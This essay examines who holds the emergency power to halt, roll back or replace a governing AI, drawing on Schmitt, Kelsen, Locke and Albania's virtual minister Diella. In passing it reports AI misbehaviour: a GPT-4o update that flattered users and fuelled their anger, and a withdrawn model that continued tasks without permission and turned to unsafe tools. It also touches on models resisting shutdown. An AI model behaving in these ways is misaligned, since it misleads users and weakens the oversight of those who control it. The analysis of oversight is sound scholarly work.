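# Emergency power to shut down, roll back or replace a governing AI, and Carl Schmitt's claim about sovereignty

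## The power to stop a governing AI, and Schmitt's claim

The emergency power over a governing AI is the power to shut it down, return it to an earlier version or replace it. A governing AI, or governing model, is an AI model that makes some of a state's standing decisions, such as who gets a disability pension, which firm wins a road contract or how much water each district may draw in a drought. Its outputs take effect as public decisions without an official deciding each case. In the case considered here, one office, perhaps a minister's or a regulator's, keeps the power to stop the model if something goes badly wrong.

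The German jurist Carl Schmitt wrote in 1922 that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception, the moment when ordinary law is suspended. If he was right, the office that can stop a governing AI may be the state's real ruler, however low its formal rank and even though it does nothing on most days. Otherwise, the law can attach conditions to this power as it does to other public powers.

### Stopping a model

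Older government software follows rules written by programmers, such as paying a set amount to anyone whose income is below a certain figure. A modern AI model instead calculates its output using numbers called weights, of which there can be hundreds of billions. Nobody chooses the weights one by one. In training, an automatic procedure runs examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has a copy of it and enough suitable computers can run the model.

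This explains most of what people can do to a model in an emergency. Switching off the computers leaves the file intact, so people can restart the model later exactly as it was. Developers also keep copies of the weights from earlier dates. Loading one restores the model as it was on that date, without the faults or corrections introduced since. A copy from January has had no training on a statute that parliament passed in March. Retraining produces new weights. Engineers start from the present file, or from nothing, and run the training procedure on different examples. They can test how the new model behaves, but they cannot work out its future decisions by inspecting the weights, and some of those decisions may surprise them.

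An emergency power over a governing model can therefore take these forms:

- A halt stops the model from running or cuts off access to it.
- A rollback puts an earlier stored version of the model back in charge.
- A replacement puts a retrained or different model in charge.

The override is the emergency power to shut down, roll back or replace a governing AI, and its holder is the person or body that can use it. A shutdown also needs a fallback, meaning whoever or whatever governs while the AI is off. For example, pension claims keep arriving after a shutdown. Clerks may process them, if the ministry still employs clerks who know the work, or an older program may. If nobody does, the claims go unpaid, which for a claimant is much the same as a refusal.

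Different people or institutions can carry out the tasks involved in using the override. Someone judges that there is an emergency, someone gives the order, and someone at the machines carries it out. A court or a parliament may review the order afterwards, and some body may have the power to make a decision that no other body can reverse. A minister with the legal right to order a halt may still depend on an engineer in another country to perform it.

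### Albania's virtual minister

No model runs a state today. The power to switch off an advanced model has already been used, when an order in June 2026 took two of the American company Anthropic's Claude models offline, but neither was a governing model. Software in high office has so far been mostly for show. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* traces the practice to 2017, when a Russian YouTuber petitioned to put Yandex's voice assistant Alisa on the presidential ballot but apparently never tried to file the papers.

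The closest current example, though not a close one, is Diella, Albania's "virtual minister" for artificial intelligence. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online services portal. According to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026), a state agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of the cabinet and promised public tenders free of all corruption. A week later its avatar gave a speech on the screens of parliament. DW quoted it as saying, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition members banged on their desks and the session broke up.

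Diella's work has been much more limited than its title suggests. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) described it in February as still a chatbot that operates within set parameters. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told Shehu that there was no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker behind the avatar. Rama has said that Diella will eventually help to monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders, but as of August the government had still not fully explained how, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). On this evidence, Diella is not a governing model. It would become one if the state awarded contracts based on its scores without an official deciding each award.

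On 8 October 2026, the Albanian Constitutional Court rejected a request to strike down parts of two presidential decrees, of 12 and 15 September 2025, on which Diella's place in the government rests. Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party had brought the request. They argued that the president had in effect created a new ministry and given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or in statute. The court addressed Diella's legal status in a statement, which the newspaper Epoka e Re printed in *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026). It said that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers.

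The court rejected the request on narrower grounds. It found that the contested passages affected only the prime minister and laid down no general rule, so it could not review them as it reviews legislation. The members of parliament had no standing to bring a dispute between branches of government because they were not a party to one. Diella did not hold a constitutional office, so the court could not examine its eligibility. The court gave its full reasons on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the majority classed Diella as a program without legal capacity, an instrument for processing data in public procurement, and neither a minister nor a ministry. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have annulled the passages as unconstitutional.

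The decrees therefore remain in force. According to Top Channel's *Ministrja Diella mbetet pjesë e qeverisë, Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën e opozitës* (2026), the decree of 15 September makes Prime Minister Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella. The day-to-day work falls to AKSHI, the National Agency for Information Society, which built the chatbot and manages the state's databases and IT systems. Nicole Anliker of the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* notes that AKSHI reports directly to the prime minister. Rama's responsibility for Diella presumably includes the power to switch it off. Microsoft or OpenAI might also be able to cut it off, depending on whose computers it runs on and what the contracts allow.

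Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. As of August they had charged the director and the deputy director but indicted no one, and IntelliNews reports that Diella's development is not among the suspect tenders. The affair still points to a problem for any future governing model. An agency that can switch off the model checking its tenders has a motive to claim an emergency whenever the checks become awkward.

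The court's principle also has a limit, and not only in Albania. It settles who is legally responsible for what a model produces, but it cannot ensure that this person reads the outputs, understands them or is able to stop them. A prime minister might hold every legal power while officials carry out a model's recommendations unread. Schmitt's theory of sovereignty is about what happens when legal control and actual control are separated in this way.

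### Schmitt and the exception

Schmitt (1888–1985) taught constitutional law in Bonn and Berlin under the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy until 1933. His *Political Theology* (1922) opens with the sentence "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." The German for "he who" is *wer* ("whoever"), so an institution can fit the description as well as a man. Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in 1933. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* recounts that he came to be known as the regime's "Crown Jurist", defended Hitler's extrajudicial killings of political opponents, and helped purge German jurisprudence of Jewish influence. He lost his position of power in 1936, after a fight with academic rivals who thought he had become a Nazi only to advance his career. He never repented, and he held no academic post after 1945.

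Scholars disagree about how far this record discredits the earlier work. Joseph Bendersky and George Schwab attribute his Nazism to ambition and opportunism, while David Dyzenhaus and William Scheuerman find its roots in his anti-liberal legal theory and his antisemitism. But even his critics think they have to answer him. Dyzenhaus has argued that John Rawls's liberalism is vulnerable to Schmitt's attack because Rawls declines to base it openly on a liberal idea of the good life. Answering Schmitt also matters in practice, because many scholars see his views as the intellectual basis of present-day calls for a strong executive that law does not restrain. Anyone who opposes those calls has to say what is wrong with his argument that no rule written in advance can settle when an emergency exists or what it will require.

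Schmitt's exception is different from a declared emergency, which is a status within the law. A constitution or statute sets out beforehand who may declare an emergency, and usually on what grounds and with what effects. El Salvador's legislature declared one in March 2022 under Article 29 of the constitution. Although its Spanish name is *régimen de excepción*, it was in form a declared emergency, not an exception in Schmitt's sense. The Roman republic likewise appointed dictators who could use force outside the ordinary law to defend the existing constitution. They were not sovereign by Schmitt's definition, because their power was temporary and came from someone else.

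Schmitt's exception is a situation that the existing law does not foresee, in which the sovereign suspends the legal order to save it. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, the sovereign is the person or institution that is in fact able to suspend the law altogether and then restore normal conditions by force, whether or not the constitution mentions any such power. In practice, a constitutional emergency power can be hard to distinguish from Schmitt's exception. After the Reichstag fire of February 1933, President Hindenburg used Article 48, the emergency article of the Weimar constitution, to suspend most civil liberties with no end date. The measure had a legal basis when he signed it, but it stayed in force until 1945, long after the Nazis had destroyed the constitutional order that Article 48 existed to protect.

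An override can be the use of a legal power or an act outside the law. Suppose a statute lets an energy regulator halt the model that runs the power grid for seventy-two hours once blackouts reach a stated number of households. A regulator who does so is using a legal power, however dramatic the effect. Suppose instead that the model starts to cut off hospitals for no reason that anyone can find. The statute covers only blackouts in homes, but an official with the right password shuts the model down anyway. That is closer to what Schmitt meant, but it still fits only loosely, because he had in mind the suspension of an entire legal order, and halting a grid model leaves the courts, the police and the criminal code in place. The more of government a model runs, the closer the likeness becomes. If a model drafts the regulations, allocates the budget and assigns the police, halting it would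 come near to suspending the state.

### Which humans

Politicians have mostly framed the issue as humans against machines. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. The principle doesn't specify which humans should have control, so very different governments could meet it. Albania already does, since people control Diella through an agency that answers to one politician. A state in which parliament, a regulator and a court each had a part in the override would also meet it, as would a state in which a single ruler could replace the governing model overnight with one trained to favour the ruler's friends.

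The first of two answers is that law can limit the override much as it limits the power to arrest or to tax. A statute can name the holder of the power and set a trigger, a condition that must be met before anyone may use it. The statute can also give each order a sunset, a date when it ends unless renewed, and let a court or a parliament overturn the holder's orders. The best evidence for this view would be cases in which a holder wanted to keep a system off, or to change it, but had to give way.

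The other answer applies Schmitt's claim to AI. On this view, the limits on the emergency power hold only in the kinds of emergency their drafters imagined. If the model fails in some other way, or the holder of the power merely declares that it has failed, someone has to decide whether the conditions for using the power are met. If the holder can enforce its own decision because it controls the machines and there is no time for an appeal, then the holder is sovereign, whatever its legal title.

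## Schmitt's argument that no rule can settle who decides

The first chapter of Schmitt's *Political Theology* (1922) takes about ten pages to argue that law cannot limit the power to deal with an extreme emergency. Schmitt does not number his steps, but the argument has four:

1. Legal rules presuppose a normal situation. A rule that water bills fall due in thirty days makes sense only while the post, the banks and the meters work. In Schmitt's words, "There exists no norm that is applicable to chaos."
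2. No rule can list every emergency in advance. Lawmakers cannot foresee the details of a future danger or what it will take to end it.
3. Someone must therefore judge whether there is an emergency and what to do about it.
4. Whoever makes these judgements stands above the rules, because this person or body decides whether the rules apply at all.

The third step contains two judgements. The German *entscheiden über*, like the English "decide on", can mean deciding that something is an exception or deciding what to do about it. Tracy Strong argues in the foreword to the English edition that Schmitt meant both, and that for him neither made sense without the other. With a governing model, the first judgement is that the model has failed too badly to be corrected in the ordinary ways. The second is whether to halt it, roll it back, replace it or leave it alone.

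In his second chapter, Schmitt argues that even in ordinary cases, a judge who applies a general rule adds something that the rule does not contain. The decision has legal force even if it is wrong. A court that misreads a tax statute has still settled the taxpayer's bill, unless a higher court reverses the ruling. This added element is small in normal times, but Schmitt thought it was all that remained in the exception.

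### The guardian's clause

Suppose a state lets a model divide a river basin's water among its districts during droughts. The model's charter has one sentence on emergencies: "The guardian may suspend the model if it causes grave public harm." The guardian is an official with a small staff. One dry August, the model cuts an upland farming district's supply by two-thirds to keep the city's hospitals running, and the district's harvest fails. The farmers' union asks the guardian to halt the model, and the city council asks the guardian to leave it on.

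The clause leaves the guardian to judge whether a lost harvest is grave, whether harm to one district is public, and whether the model or the drought caused the harm. Both sides appeal to the public interest. Schmitt observed that every party to a conflict wants the general good, so the dispute is about what it consists of. He added that public order looks very different to a military bureaucracy, a commercially minded local government and a radical party. A guardian who used to run a hospital may likewise judge an emergency differently from one who used to farm.

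Parliament therefore defines grave public harm as death, serious injury or the lasting loss of a livelihood. The guardian can no longer halt the model merely because its allocations embarrass the government. But whether one failed harvest causes a lasting loss depends on the farmers' debts, state compensation and next year's rain, so the guardian still has to judge, though on a narrower question.

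Next, parliament replaces the definition with a number. The guardian may suspend the model once 5,000 households have had no piped water for forty-eight hours. Anyone with access to the figures can now see that a halt at 300 households is unlawful, so the number limits the guardian quite well in the cases it fits. But somebody still has to count the households. If the water company's engineers do it, they in effect judge whether the guardian may act. If the model collates the meter readings, the power to stop the model depends on the model's own output.

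The number also covers only the kind of harm its drafters had in mind. If the model fills the city's pipes from a reservoir contaminated with pesticide, the count of households without water stays at zero while people fall ill. The guardian must then either leave the model running or halt it without legal authority. If an earthquake breaks the mains and 6,000 households lose their water, the rule says the guardian "may" suspend the model, so the guardian decides whether to suspend a model that didn't cause the outage.

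Finally, parliament extends the clause to "any comparable harm", to cover cases such as the reservoir, and allows the high court to annul a suspension. The court now makes the final legal judgement about harm, but the guardian still judges first, and its decision stands until the court rules. If a hearing takes ten days and the crops die in six, the judges can annul the suspension but cannot save the crops. They also need experts to tell them what is happening in the water system and engineers to restart the model.

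None of these amendments removes the need for judgement, so Schmitt is right to that extent. But they change who judges, what question they judge, and who can correct them, and his fourth step does not account for those changes.

### Three meanings of "decides"

Under the final version of the charter, "Who decides?" has more than one true answer. Logically, someone must decide, because applying a general rule to a case requires judgement. This is as true of a parking rule as of an emergency clause, and it implies nothing about how many deciders there are or how much power they have. Legally, the guardian decides first and the court makes the final decision. In practice, the decider is whichever of them prevails when they disagree. If the court orders the model back on and the guardian refuses, the outcome depends on which of them the engineers, and perhaps the police, obey.

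The German sociologist Helmut Schelsky, who drew on Schmitt, defined sovereignty in this last sense in 1961. *Automatic Leviathan* (Guilhot, 2020) recounts his view that the sovereign is whoever controls the most effective scientific and technical means in a society. By that definition, a foreign company that ran the computers and could ignore both the guardian and the court would be sovereign in the river basin. But people with great technical power often obey people without any. An engineer who could black out a city normally obeys the manager, who obeys the regulator. To know who would prevail in a dispute, one has to know whose orders people will follow as well as who can reach the switch.

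Schmitt shifts among all three senses. He needs the logical one for his third step, and he often identifies the sovereign with whoever can actually suspend the law. But he refused to treat sovereignty as mere force. He cited Rousseau's remark that the pistol in a robber's hand is also a power, and wrote that power proves nothing in law. He called the connection between actual power and the highest legal power the fundamental problem of the concept of sovereignty. His first three steps do not solve this problem, because they show only that someone has to judge. The law could still choose that judge, and the judge could still lose a contest of power.

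### Kelsen's reply

Schmitt's main opponent was Hans Kelsen, a jurist who helped draft Austria's 1920 constitution. Kelsen held that the state and its legal order are the same thing. In his view, a rule can get its validity only from another rule, so the chain of authority runs from an official's order up through the statutes to the constitution and never ends in a person.

This explains why the guardian differs from a hacker. Both can make the model stop, but only the guardian's act counts as a suspension, because the charter gives that office the power. Kelsen later made a similar point in his *Pure Theory of Law* with a gangster and a tax official who both demand money, where a law authorises only the official's demand. On this view a decider holds office only through a legal rule, and the lawmakers who create the office can also limit it.

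Schmitt replied that Kelsen had solved the problem of sovereignty by denying that it existed. He argued that a legal rule specifies how to decide a case but not who should decide it. This is false as a general claim. The charter, for example, assigns the decision to the guardian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that modern legal systems contain many such norms of competence, which are rules about who may decide what. Someone appointed by law to interpret a rule may have the power to bind others even by a mistaken decision, but that hardly makes them sovereign.

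A better reply for Schmitt is that rules of competence also need someone to apply them. Suppose the prime minister dismisses the guardian on the morning of the emergency and appoints another, but the first guardian calls the dismissal unlawful. Both now claim the power to suspend the model, and a rule giving that power to the guardian cannot settle which of them is the guardian. A court can settle the dispute, unless the parties also disagree about who sits on the court.

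Schmitt thought that arguments about sovereignty had always concerned cases the law doesn't provide for. The German jurist Gerhard Anschütz considered one such case, a state left without a budget law, and concluded that how to proceed was not a legal question: "Here is where public law stops." Schmitt considered this an evasion. Bismarck had governed Prussia without an approved budget in the 1860s, so somebody had decided the matter even if the law did not settle it. The same could happen under a charter that provides for halting a model but not for rolling it back. Jurists might agree that the charter has a gap, but a technician who loaded last year's version would still have decided the matter in practice.

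This reply shows that law depends on officials who agree, at least roughly, on which rules are in force and who holds which office. Kelsen accepted something close to this, since he thought a legal order is valid only if people by and large obey it. But the obedience of thousands of clerks, judges and police officers is not a decision by one sovereign, and a ruler who suspends the law needs their obedience too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schmitt's sovereign can succeed only with the support of a large and powerful enough part of the population.

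Schmitt and Kelsen also disagreed about which institution should protect the constitution. Schmitt wanted the president to do it, while Kelsen defended a constitutional court in two texts of 1929 and 1931, collected in a German edition as *Who Should Be the Guardian of the Constitution?* (2019). One of his reasons was that the government and parliament are parties to the dispute in the most serious breaches, so a third body should judge. The same reasoning counts against letting the guardian of the water model judge whether the guardian's own orders are legal.

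### From "someone" to one unbounded decider

Schmitt's fourth step does not follow from his third. Someone must judge, but it need not be the same body every time, or an unaccountable one. Parliament could let the guardian judge whether the harm is grave, have a panel of hydrologists choose between a halt and a rollback, and give the court power to review both decisions.

Schmitt rules out shared emergency power by relying on the sixteenth-century French jurist Jean Bodin, who held that sovereignty is indivisible. In Schmitt's summary, Bodin argued that if a prince had to consult a senate or the people before setting the law aside, sometimes the prince and sometimes the people would rule, and this would be "contrary to all reason and all law." But this is only a description of shared emergency power and an assertion that it is absurd. Many people would want the arrangement because it divides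 power, which is why Bodin disliked it.

The need for speed is a better argument for a single decider. If the guardian and the hydrologists must agree while contaminated water is flowing, a deadlock leaves the model running. That is a good reason to let one person act first, but it doesn't affect whether a court should be able to reverse the decision a week later.

Schmitt's wording is also more cautious than his famous definition. He writes that a constitution can at most indicate who may act in the exception, and that if no controls apply to that action, it is clear who the sovereign is. A few pages later he concedes that mutual controls, time limits and lists of permitted measures would make the question of sovereignty less significant, though they would not eliminate it. Making the question less significant might be enough for someone drafting a charter.

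He thought the question would remain because he defined the exception narrowly. It involves unlimited authority and the suspension of the whole existing order, and he wrote that not every police measure or emergency decree amounts to one. This makes his claim hard to apply to AI. A poisoned reservoir is not an exception in his narrow sense, so his argument does not show that law cannot limit the guardian's response to it. If the word instead covers every serious failure of a governing model, it includes many situations in which courts, ministries and police forces are still working and can hold the guardian to the rules.

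John Locke had already accepted much of Schmitt's starting point without reaching his conclusion. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), Locke defined prerogative as the executive's power to act at its discretion for the public good, without the authority of the law and sometimes against it. He argued that legislators cannot foresee everything, and that a legislature is often not in session and usually too large to act quickly. His example is pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire next door from spreading. Locke's chapter on prerogative comes close to the first three steps of Schmitt's argument, although Schmitt wrote that the exception had no place in Locke's theory.

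For Locke, however, the ruler holds this discretion in trust. If a ruler abuses it, the people may limit it by express laws without taking away anything that belonged to the ruler. A guardian acts within prerogative when halting the water model to keep pesticide out of the city's taps, even if the charter's threshold has not been reached, but not when halting it to win votes in the uplands.

Locke then asked who is to judge whether a ruler has used prerogative well. He answered that "there can be no judge on earth" between an executive and a legislature that meets only when the executive summons it. The people can only "appeal to heaven", which in practice means resisting by force. Locke expected them to do so only when a majority felt the harm, so a single upland district would get little protection. But his answer depends on the fact that the king called parliament in the England of his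 day. The river basin does have a judge if its high court can hear a challenge to a suspension without the guardian's permission.

In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), David Dyzenhaus argues that law still applies in emergencies because it includes principles as well as rules. These principles, for instance that officials must act fairly, give reasons and treat people as equals, apply even to events that nobody foresaw. In the reservoir case, the guardian may have no rule that fits but can still publish the test results, halt only the part of the system that draws on the reservoir and hand the evidence to the court.

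Dyzenhaus is especially worried by what he calls grey holes, where procedures look like legal control but leave the government free to do as it likes. Letting a court hear challenges to a suspension but requiring it to accept the guardian's account of the facts would create a grey hole. Adrian Vermeule, an American legal scholar sympathetic to Schmitt, replied in *Our Schmittian Administrative Law* (2009) that such holes are unavoidable, because administrative law is full of open standards like "reasonable" that judges apply more leniently in a crisis.

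A British case of December 2004 supports each of them in part. The government had detained foreign terrorism suspects without trial, citing a public emergency. Eight of the nine judges in the country's highest court declined to overrule the government on whether the emergency existed, but seven of the nine found the detentions disproportionate and discriminatory. The ruling did not itself free the detainees, but parliament replaced the scheme the following March. Schmitt thought that deciding whether there is an emergency and deciding how to respond were inseparable, but here the court effectively checked the government on the response while doing little to check it on whether there was an emergency.

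Schmitt could answer that the ruling had an effect only because ministers chose to respect it. That is true, and his argument keeps some force in a breakdown where nobody knows whose orders officials will follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects that many Western democracies may have nobody who could successfully suspend the whole legal order, yet these countries plainly have a legal order. It concludes that Schmitt's claim must be about what makes a legal order legitimate, not about what it takes for one to exist.

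### Two kinds of dictator

A year before *Political Theology*, Schmitt's *Dictatorship* (1921) distinguished two ways of setting law aside. A commissarial dictator receives a commission from an existing authority and suspends the law to save it. The task ends when conditions allow the law to work again. Schmitt compared this to self-defence, where the attack determines the response needed. In his view, a dictatorship that does not aim to make itself unnecessary is mere despotism.

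A sovereign dictator tries to remove the existing order and create the conditions for a new constitution. This dictator claims to act for the people, whose power to make a constitution does not come from any constitution already in force. Schmitt's example is the National Convention in revolutionary France, which met in September 1792 to draft a constitution. It produced one in June 1793, and the voters approved it. In October, with France at war and facing counter-revolution at home, the Convention suspended the new constitution until peace came. The constitution never took effect, and the Convention went on governing in the people's name.

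A guardian who halts the water model under the charter, deals with the fault and switches the same model back on resembles a commissarial dictator on a small scale. Someone who rolls the model back may intend the same thing, but they restore an earlier order, without any changes parliament has since made to the farmers' water rights.

When a guardian replaces the model, much depends on who chooses the new model's aims. If parliament set them, the guardian is still carrying out a commission. A guardian who chooses them alone, and claims to speak for the people against the charter, is closer to a sovereign dictator, although the comparison is strained unless the model runs much more of the state than its water supply. Whether the guardian replaces the model or only shuts it down does not settle the matter, because a guardian who halts the model with no intention of restarting it, and hands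 its work to political allies, may also be founding a new order.

A commissarial dictator, like the Roman ones, holds power on someone else's commission. So even on Schmitt's theory, a guardian whom parliament can dismiss during a halt is not sovereign.

Schmitt may not have held firmly to this distinction. In *From Constitutional Technique to Caesarist Ploy* (2013), John McCormick argues that Schmitt at first separated dictatorship from Caesarism, the rule of a popular strongman, but then blurred the two, first in *Dictatorship* itself and then openly in his later Weimar writings. McCormick also holds that *Political Theology* abandons much of what was valuable in *Dictatorship*. Strong disagrees and reads *Political Theology* as an account of the power that makes both kinds of dictatorship possible.

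In *State of Exception*, the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben argues that emergency rule, meant to be provisional, became a normal way of governing during the twentieth century. He traces the change back at least to a decree Napoleon issued in December 1811. French jurists have since distinguished a "fictitious or political" state of siege from a military one. In the world wars, every belligerent state resorted to a state of exception. The Reichstag fire decree also fits his account well. These examples show that emergency rule can outlast its emergency, but they don't establish that it always will, because they leave out the emergencies that ended on time.

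If Agamben is right, Schmitt's theory also has a problem, because Schmitt's sovereign suspends the law to restore a normal situation. Suppose the guardian halts the water model in August and a committee of the guardian's choosing divides the water by hand. Winter rains fill the reservoirs, but in spring the committee is still dividing the water because each month has brought some reason to delay the restart, such as an unfinished test or a forecast of another dry summer. A charter that regulates only the order to halt would not constrain this guardian, who can keep the model off without issuing another order.

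## What halting, rolling back and replacing a model each decide

A guardian who halts a river basin's water model in August and keeps it off into spring has great power over the basin, but the halt is only a veto, because it removes one model without choosing another. A rollback lets the guardian choose among stored versions, perhaps a dozen after a few years of updates. A replacement lets the guardian choose any model that anyone could train, including one built to favour the uplands. A charter that allows all three in a single phrase gives the guardian something close to the power to make policy, even if parliament thought it was approving only a power to halt.

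Halts also differ in breadth. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine won't stop them. Some products offer narrower halts, such as Agent Kill Switch from Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft, which lets an operator stop a single request, a session, one AI agent or a company's entire account. A narrow halt does less damage, but it gives the person who controls it more choice over what to stop. A minister who can only switch off a whole benefits model has to weigh all the claimants together, while one who can switch it off by region could keep it running where it favours the government's voters and leave everyone else waiting for a clerk to handle their claims.

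A model that could prevent people from halting it would hold the final decision. However, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

### Five versions and one veto

Suppose a governing model runs a disability benefits agency. The developer delivers a new version at the start of each year for five years, and the agency tests each one on the same thousand old claims. The agency's guardian may halt any version on the day it arrives. If it does, whoever or whatever was already deciding claims continues. At the outset that means clerks, who approved 58% of the old claims. Parliament has not changed the rules on who qualifies, but the guardian wants to cut spending and halts every version except the third.

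| Year | New version | Test claims it approves | Guardian's act | Who decides claims that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 66% | Halt | Clerks |
| 2 | Second | 61% | Halt | Clerks |
| 3 | Third | 44% | None | Third version |
| 4 | Fourth | 59% | Halt | Third version |
| 5 | Fifth | 63% | Halt | Third version |

The guardian has a reason each time, such as a data leak or a security flaw. A court that examined the four orders separately might uphold them all. Together, the orders have put the strictest version in charge for three years, although the guardian never had the power to appoint a model.

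The guardian can still choose only from what the developer delivers. If all five versions had approved more claims than the clerks did, the strictest option would have been to keep the clerks. But a developer who wants to keep the contract will notice after two refusals what the guardian dislikes, and may train the third version to avoid it. A veto can therefore influence training even if the guardian gives no instructions.

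A limit on repeat use changes which version is running at the end. If the law allows one halt in five years, the guardian can use it against the fourth version and keep the third for a second year, but the fifth then takes over. If the guardian saves the halt for the fifth version, the fourth stays in charge. Keeping the third version to the end takes two halts, and keeping out the first two versions as well takes four.

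The drawback of allowing only one halt is that the guardian could not stop a second dangerous version. Parliament could instead let the guardian order the first halt alone and require another body's consent for any further halt. The guardian could then still stop a second faulty version, but could not choose a preferred version alone.

Any such limit has to count rollbacks too. A guardian who can only halt must judge each version before seeing the next, and can't return to an earlier version if the later ones turn out worse. A guardian who can also roll back can let all five run, compare their results and return to the third with one order. A guardian who can order a replacement doesn't have to accept 44%, because the developer could train a sixth version to approve 30%.

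### Rollbacks and vetoes at AI companies

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version back first and paying users later on Tuesday.

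OpenAI made the decision itself, whoever inside the company gave the order. It had also decided to release the update, even though some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. Its automated tests looked good, a small group of trial users seemed to like the new version, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A government that relied on the developer to raise the alarm would have depended on the same people who had just approved the update.

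The rollback also removed more than the flattery, because OpenAI withdrew the whole update, including changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. A benefits agency that rolled back its model in this way could lose corrections that courts had ordered.

OpenAI's explanation of the fault is also relevant to replacing a model. The developers had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Someone who orders a replacement chooses the aims of the training, but may get a model that pursues them in a way nobody wanted.

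In 2026, faults kept appearing after models were released. According to aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, users complained in April and May about the quality of new flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies eventually admitted to problems.

In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done. Pearl's *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's account that the model would sometimes continue a task without asking permission or turn to outside tools that might be unsafe. The cancellation was a veto, like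 the guardian's halt in the fourth year of the example. OpenAI did not have to restore an earlier model, because GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, was already in use. It did give up some progress, since the new model was reportedly less prone to laziness.

When a developer retires old models, there are fewer versions to roll back to. *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (Digital Matters, 2026) lists OpenAI's shutdowns of GPT-5 and o3. OpenAI may well keep the weights, but a customer who rents a model over the internet cannot go back to one that the company no longer offers. One American bill mentions reverting to an earlier version, but to be sure it could do so, a state would need its own copy of the weights or a contract obliging the developer to keep old versions available.

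A rented model may also change without an order from anyone in government. Developers let customers request a model either by a fixed identifier, which always means the same version, or by an alias, which the developer can point to a newer one. Digital Matters' *How to Pin AI Model Versions So Your CMS Plugins Keep Working* (2026) explains the difference for website operators. If a benefits agency's software used an alias, the developer could in effect replace the governing model when there was no emergency, and the officials responsible for it might learn of the change from claimants.

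The developer also decides when a new model will exist. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks and might extend the delay in January. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, but critics question the company's motives, as Wright (2026) reports in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*. A minister with full legal authority to replace a faulty model could make little use of that authority until the developer finished a new one.

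### Who decides claims during a halt

Suppose the benefits agency's model is halted. The agency still receives 40,000 claims a month, but its fifty clerks can each decide only eight a day, or 8,000 between them in a month of twenty working days. The backlog grows by 32,000 a month, and after three months 96,000 people are waiting. Whoever sets the order of the queue now has much of the power that the model had. If the clerks take the simplest claims first, people with rare or complicated illnesses wait longest.

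The agency could choose a different fallback. It could pay every new claimant provisionally until the model is running again, which would raise spending. It could pay no new claimants, which would cut spending without a vote in parliament. Or it could bring back an old rule-based program, which would be quick but would apply the rules in force when programmers last updated it. The same order to halt would help different people depending on the fallback.

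So the choice of fallback is part of the override. Even if a guardian can halt the model only on strict conditions, one who also appoints the official in charge of the clerks can use a single emergency to move thousands of decisions a month to an ally. That guardian also has a reason to judge the model's faults serious and its repairs incomplete. Parliament can weaken this incentive by naming the fallback in advance and putting it under someone who does not answer to the guardian.

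The harm a halt does depends on how much the agency relies on the model. In the first year of automation, the agency might still have 400 clerks who can decide 64,000 claims a month, so a halt would be a nuisance. Ten years later, if most of them have retired and nobody has trained successors, the same order under the same law would leave tens of thousands of people without a decision on their claims.

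At that point the guardian may be able to get a great deal just by threatening a halt. For example, it could phone the agency's director and threaten to switch the model off on Friday unless the agency tightens the test for back pain. A halt would add 32,000 people to the queue each month, so the director will be tempted to accept any demand that does less harm than that. Courts would find such threats hard to control because they usually review orders, and the guardian has not issued one. The model stays on, and the records show only that the agency changed a test.

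The threat is believable only if the guardian could stand the consequences of carrying it out. A minister whom claimants would blame at the next election may be bluffing. A little-known appointed official, or a supplier in another country, has less to lose. But an honest guardian with good evidence of a fault may leave the model running because a halt would hurt more people than the fault does. Keeping enough trained clerks reduces both dangers, though the agency would have to pay for staff it hopes not to need, an expense that a finance ministry will probably question.

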